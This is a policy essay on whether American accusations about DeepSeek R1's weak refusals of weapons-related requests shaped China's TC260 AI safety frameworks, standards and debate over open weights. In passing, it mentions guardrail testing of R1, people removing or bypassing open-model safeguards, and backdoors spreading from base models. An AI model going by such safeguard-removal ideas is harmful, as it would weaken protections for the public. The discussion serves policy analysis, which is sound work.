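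These bans would do almost nothing to prevent weapons misuse. They keep officials' prompts away from a company in China, but they do not affect downloaded copies of the model. Governments started with their own civil servants' phones, which suggests that weapons were not their main concern.

A US House committee that investigates competition with China reported on DeepSeek in April 2025. Its main findings were that the app sends Americans' data to China, that the model's answers follow the Communist Party's line, that DeepSeek probably copied from American models, and that it appeared to rely on advanced Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the United States restricts from export to China. The committee recommended wider and better-enforced export controls, action on the risks from Chinese models, and preparation for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. The last two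 recommendations could cover weapons misuse, but none of the main findings concerned it.

The US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, as Amodei had urged, but allowed sales again that summer. It said it was concerned that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers, and did not mention DeepSeek's weak refusals in that explanation. Chip controls also could not have affected a model that was already public.

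CAISI came closest of any government body to taking up the accusation when, in September 2025, it tested whether DeepSeek's models refused harmful requests. NIST used the results to warn people against relying on Chinese AI but did not propose rules for Chinese developers.

No foreign government appears to have publicly asked China to write standards on CBRN misuse in response to DeepSeek. The United States was badly placed to ask. CSIS notes that President Trump, in his first weeks in office, had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI regulation and called for the private sector to strengthen America's lead. Governments could also impose bans and export controls by themselves, whereas a Chinese standard would have needed Beijing's agreement.

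## Did TC260's later documents change because of the accusations?

TC260 wrote more about weapons, and much more about open models, in the two frameworks it published after DeepSeek released R1. The accusations were probably not the main reason, because the new passages match the spread of Chinese open-weight models and the growing abilities of AI agents more closely than what Amodei and Enkrypt AI had said. No TC260 document described here requires a developer to test for weapons knowledge before publishing a model's weights.

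### Framework 2.0

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, a little over seven months after the accusations. It warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The concern is who could obtain such knowledge from general models, which learn from a wide range of text, including some dual-use material. Sheehan and Singer call this passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement of the problem.

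TC260 also described how extremists and terrorists could get such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The model can then explain material it never learned in training, so a novice might get usable help from technical papers he could neither find nor understand alone.

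One of TC260's countermeasures, keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training, was already in Framework 1.0. It does little about retrieval, because retrieved documents reach the model after training. Sheehan and Singer count CBRN misuse as part of "a significant evolution in risks covered", which overstates the change. Framework 1.0 had already warned that AI could help people without expertise make and use these weapons, and Concordia AI credited it at the time with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". Version 2.0 mainly better explains how the misuse might happen.

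The change on open models was larger. In 1.0, TC260 mentioned flaws that a fine-tuned model inherits from its foundation model. In 2.0, it tied this problem to open-source models, whose defects can spread and grow as users adapt them. It also added that open foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", a risk of deliberate misuse that 1.0 had not connected with open weights.

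TC260's proposed remedy is much weaker than its warning. It proposed only to strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from foundation models and open-source models, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such an assessment might detect a back door that spreads from a base model to the models built on it, but it would not stop someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals, since that person wants the flaw and has no reason to look for it.

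### Framework 3.0

In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 came closer to the central problem. Under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms, it noted that poor alignment during training can leave a model without properly learned safety rules. It also said that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy.

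In the same clause, TC260 also criticised closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit the rules, users cannot adjust them, and the safeguards distinguish poorly between situations. TC260 thus treated removable safeguards as a drawback of open models, alongside the drawbacks of closed ones. It did not say in that clause that a sufficiently dangerous model should stay closed.

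In the opening principles, TC260 called for active study of shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The request is modest, because it is for research and the same sentence makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". Still, including catastrophic risk among the governing principles gives Chinese researchers an official text to cite when they ask for something firmer.

In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a republished interview from the state broadcaster CCTV, the interviewer said that 3.0 also sets out prohibited acts and red lines for downloading and using open-source models. The guest, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, talked about matching the strictness of safety measures to the level of risk and did not address those rules. They could still be useful with companies inside China, even if they would not stop a terrorist.

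AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, take up much more of the document. TC260 gave them their own category of risk and a nine-page appendix. Wen explained 3.0 as a response to models that had moved from answering questions to taking action. The headline of a China Daily comment page, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), was also about agents.

### Standards and guidelines

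All three frameworks are nonbinding, though Wen pointed out that regulators can use version 3.0 as a benchmark when dealing with a company. Firmer requirements have to come through standards and the assessments attached to them.

The national standards on generative AI security of April 2025 came less than three months after the accusations and covered only current harms, as the 2024 draft had. The timing weakens this as evidence that the accusations had no effect, because TC260 had put its draft out for comment almost a year earlier and a standard so close to approval is hard to reopen. But TC260 already had a refusal test, and adding weapons to its list of risks would have been the simplest answer to Amodei's complaint.

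TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies are better evidence. They date from September 2025, the same month as Framework 2.0, so the committee had just written about terrorists and weapons knowledge. Yet the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Emergency planning is an obvious place to say what a company should do if it discovers that a public model gives useful help with a pathogen.

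A standard on grading risks may eventually matter more. TC260 introduced five risk levels in Framework 2.0, from low to extremely serious, based on where an AI system operates, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Ten days later it invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives the standard's working title as "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application".

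The word "application" is a problem for open weights because a developer publishing a model does not know what people will build with it, and so has no application to grade. Scale is also a poor guide to weapons risk. One person trying to make a nerve agent with a copy of a model on a private computer could score low on that factor. TC260 could avoid these problems by grading a model's capabilities before release, but the published factors do not amount to a test of weapons knowledge.

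Chinese officials are fairly open about the lack of testing. Wang Zhiwei works at the CAC's data and technology support centre, which helped to write 3.0. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China's national radio, he said that the country urgently needed routine professional testing of safety guardrails, and tests for contaminated training data and for back doors in open-source components. Enkrypt AI and Cisco had done roughly this kind of guardrail testing on R1 nineteen months earlier.

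Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also worked on 3.0, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. A weapons test would fit easily into such a system, but someone would first have to write it and decide what score should stop a release.

### Why the documents changed

The publication dates provide almost no evidence about whether the accusations influenced the documents. TC260 has issued a version of the framework during the CAC's cybersecurity week every September since 2024, and it would very likely have issued one in September 2025 even if nobody had tested R1. It had also drawn up its plan for turning version 1.0 into standards before the accusations.

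The wording of 2.0 is more informative, because it addresses different problems from the ones the accusers raised. Amodei and the security firms complained that DeepSeek's models did not refuse harmful requests, while TC260 wrote about retrieval, training data and the training of malicious models. The largest addition in 2.0 concerns open weights, whose importance Amodei had played down.

China's computer emergency response centre, which led the work on 2.0, said in the CAC's announcement (translated by Geopolitechs) that it made the update because AI had advanced rapidly and new opportunities and challenges had followed. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the preface to 2.0 attributed the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including high-performance reasoning models. Sheehan and Singer also attribute it to reasoning models, and to the worldwide spread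 of open-source models.

R1 was the best-known Chinese model of both kinds, so DeepSeek probably influenced Framework 2.0 through its technical and commercial success. Even if R1 had firmly refused harmful requests and no American had complained about it, Chinese companies would still have copied its open release, and TC260 would still have had most of its reasons to write about open models.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an expert explainer of 2.0, thought one of its most important updates was the discussion of extreme risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. As quoted by Sheehan and Singer, he described what the drafters had brought into policy and did not attribute it to criticism of DeepSeek. He too seems to have overstated how much 2.0 differed from 1.0.

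The official reasons for 3.0 are different again. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement carried by the state news agency, cites only new trends and new challenges. TC260's preface cites agents that plan long tasks, automated cyberattacks, and models that may improve themselves faster than people can follow. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

People in China were clearly thinking about stronger models by then. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a discussion among China specialists, links greater Chinese attention to AI risk with fast progress in frontier AI. Anthropic's Mythos model made a particular impression in spring 2026. That May, *AI Safety in China* summarised Chinese authors who cited Mythos and the International AI Safety Report as evidence that managing AI risk had become a global problem.

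Talks with the United States could also have caused changes in 3.0, but not in 2.0, which TC260 published eight months before the two governments launched an AI dialogue in May 2026. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation with Sheehan and the former White House official Julian Gewirtz, attributes Beijing's shift largely to the technology itself and to groups inside China, citing Framework 2.0 as part of the evidence.

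Unofficial talks have had a more visible effect on Chinese writing about weapons. In February 2026 scholars from Tsinghua University discussed misuse by terrorists and criminals with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. A month later they published a collection on the subject, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), which they said grew out of those meetings. Foreigners can evidently help to put misuse on the Chinese agenda through private discussions with Chinese scholars.

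Official concern about weapons also remained uneven. China's arms control white paper of late 2025 raised the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but *AI Safety in China* found that it did not address other CBRN misuse involving AI. Amodei's claim was about biological weapons, and the white paper would have been a natural place to mention them if his claim had alarmed Beijing. In May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, people in Chinese industry were still mostly occupied with chip restrictions, filing models with regulators, content rules and copyright.

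It is still reasonable to think the accusations had some influence. Chinese officials would hardly credit an American rival for an idea, so their silence about Amodei proves little. They can also criticize him while working on the risks he describes. On the day TC260 released 3.0, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun sharply rebuked Amodei for a new essay on AI risk (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The same day, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic was warning about.

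TC260's drafters must also have known about the accusations. The acknowledgements of 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, whose researchers follow foreign tests of Chinese models closely. TC260 expanded its weapons passage in the first version written after those tests. A year later, it described poorly trained and removable safeguards, which fairly describes what testers had found in DeepSeek's models.

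The accusations may have had a small influence on these passages, but the spread of open models and the progress of the technology are enough to explain them. Clearer signs of influence would be a required test of whether models refuse weapons questions, or a check on a model's weapons knowledge before its developer publishes the weights. The TC260 documents discussed here contain neither. At most, the complaints about DeepSeek probably gave some drafters one more example of a risk they had already written down. A memoir or drafting minutes could change that judgement, since the final text doesn't show what committee members argued in private.

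The intended audience also counts against a strong effect. Sheehan and Singer judge 2.0 to be mainly a domestic document, even though TC260 published it with an official English translation, which might suggest a reply to foreign critics. Their reasons are that it lays out work for Chinese ministries and standards bodies, and that it came out at a domestic event a week before a United Nations meeting where China presented a different AI initiative.

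### Restricting open weights

By 2026 the Chinese debate had moved on to whether the state should restrict open weights at all. Webster notes that observers had been predicting such restrictions since R1 came out, but the open releases continued. Xi Jinping's July speech called for both openness and control, so people on either side can quote it.

That same month, with Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closing in on the best American models, policy analysts told Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that regulation might soon change. They worry that open releases carry more risk when a model is close to the frontier, especially as its safeguards depend on the goodwill of whoever downloads it. When Chinese models were well behind, an open release added little to what a criminal could already get. Hall makes a similar point in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach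 to AI safety* about the limits of safeguards that only a developer controls.

Chinese developers reply that openness helps defenders, since security teams can inspect an open model, alter it and use it to protect their own systems. This argument is stronger for hacking than for weapons, because defenders can patch software within days of finding a flaw but have no equally quick way to protect a population exposed to a new pathogen.

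Beijing also has commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep models open. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, sees the AI race as a decade-long contest over whose technology developing countries will use and who will set the global rules. She thinks this helps explain both China's tighter regulation and its willingness to slow some model releases. Free model weights attract users in poorer countries, but a disaster involving a Chinese model would drive those users away.

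By the autumn, weapons had some place in the debate. On 10 September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from the combination of AI and biology. Two weeks later, Xi met President Trump in Washington and called for the two countries to jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Neither government agreed to slow anything down, but *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) lists two results of the meeting, a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents.

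The commerce ministry came closest to introducing a state check on open weights. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. Everything DeepSeek had already published would therefore stay available. A future release that used a listed technology might need a licence, which would let officials examine the model before people abroad could download it.

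The ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims, but the reported terms do not include a test for weapons knowledge. Export control is also an odd way to prevent misuse, because it covers technology leaving China, and a dangerous model could do just as much harm at home. Concordia AI wrote in its October brief that the controls were "not the end of open weight". DeepSeek's own policy of December 2026, as TechNode reported it, goes further than the draft by making chemical and biological risk part of the decision to release weights.
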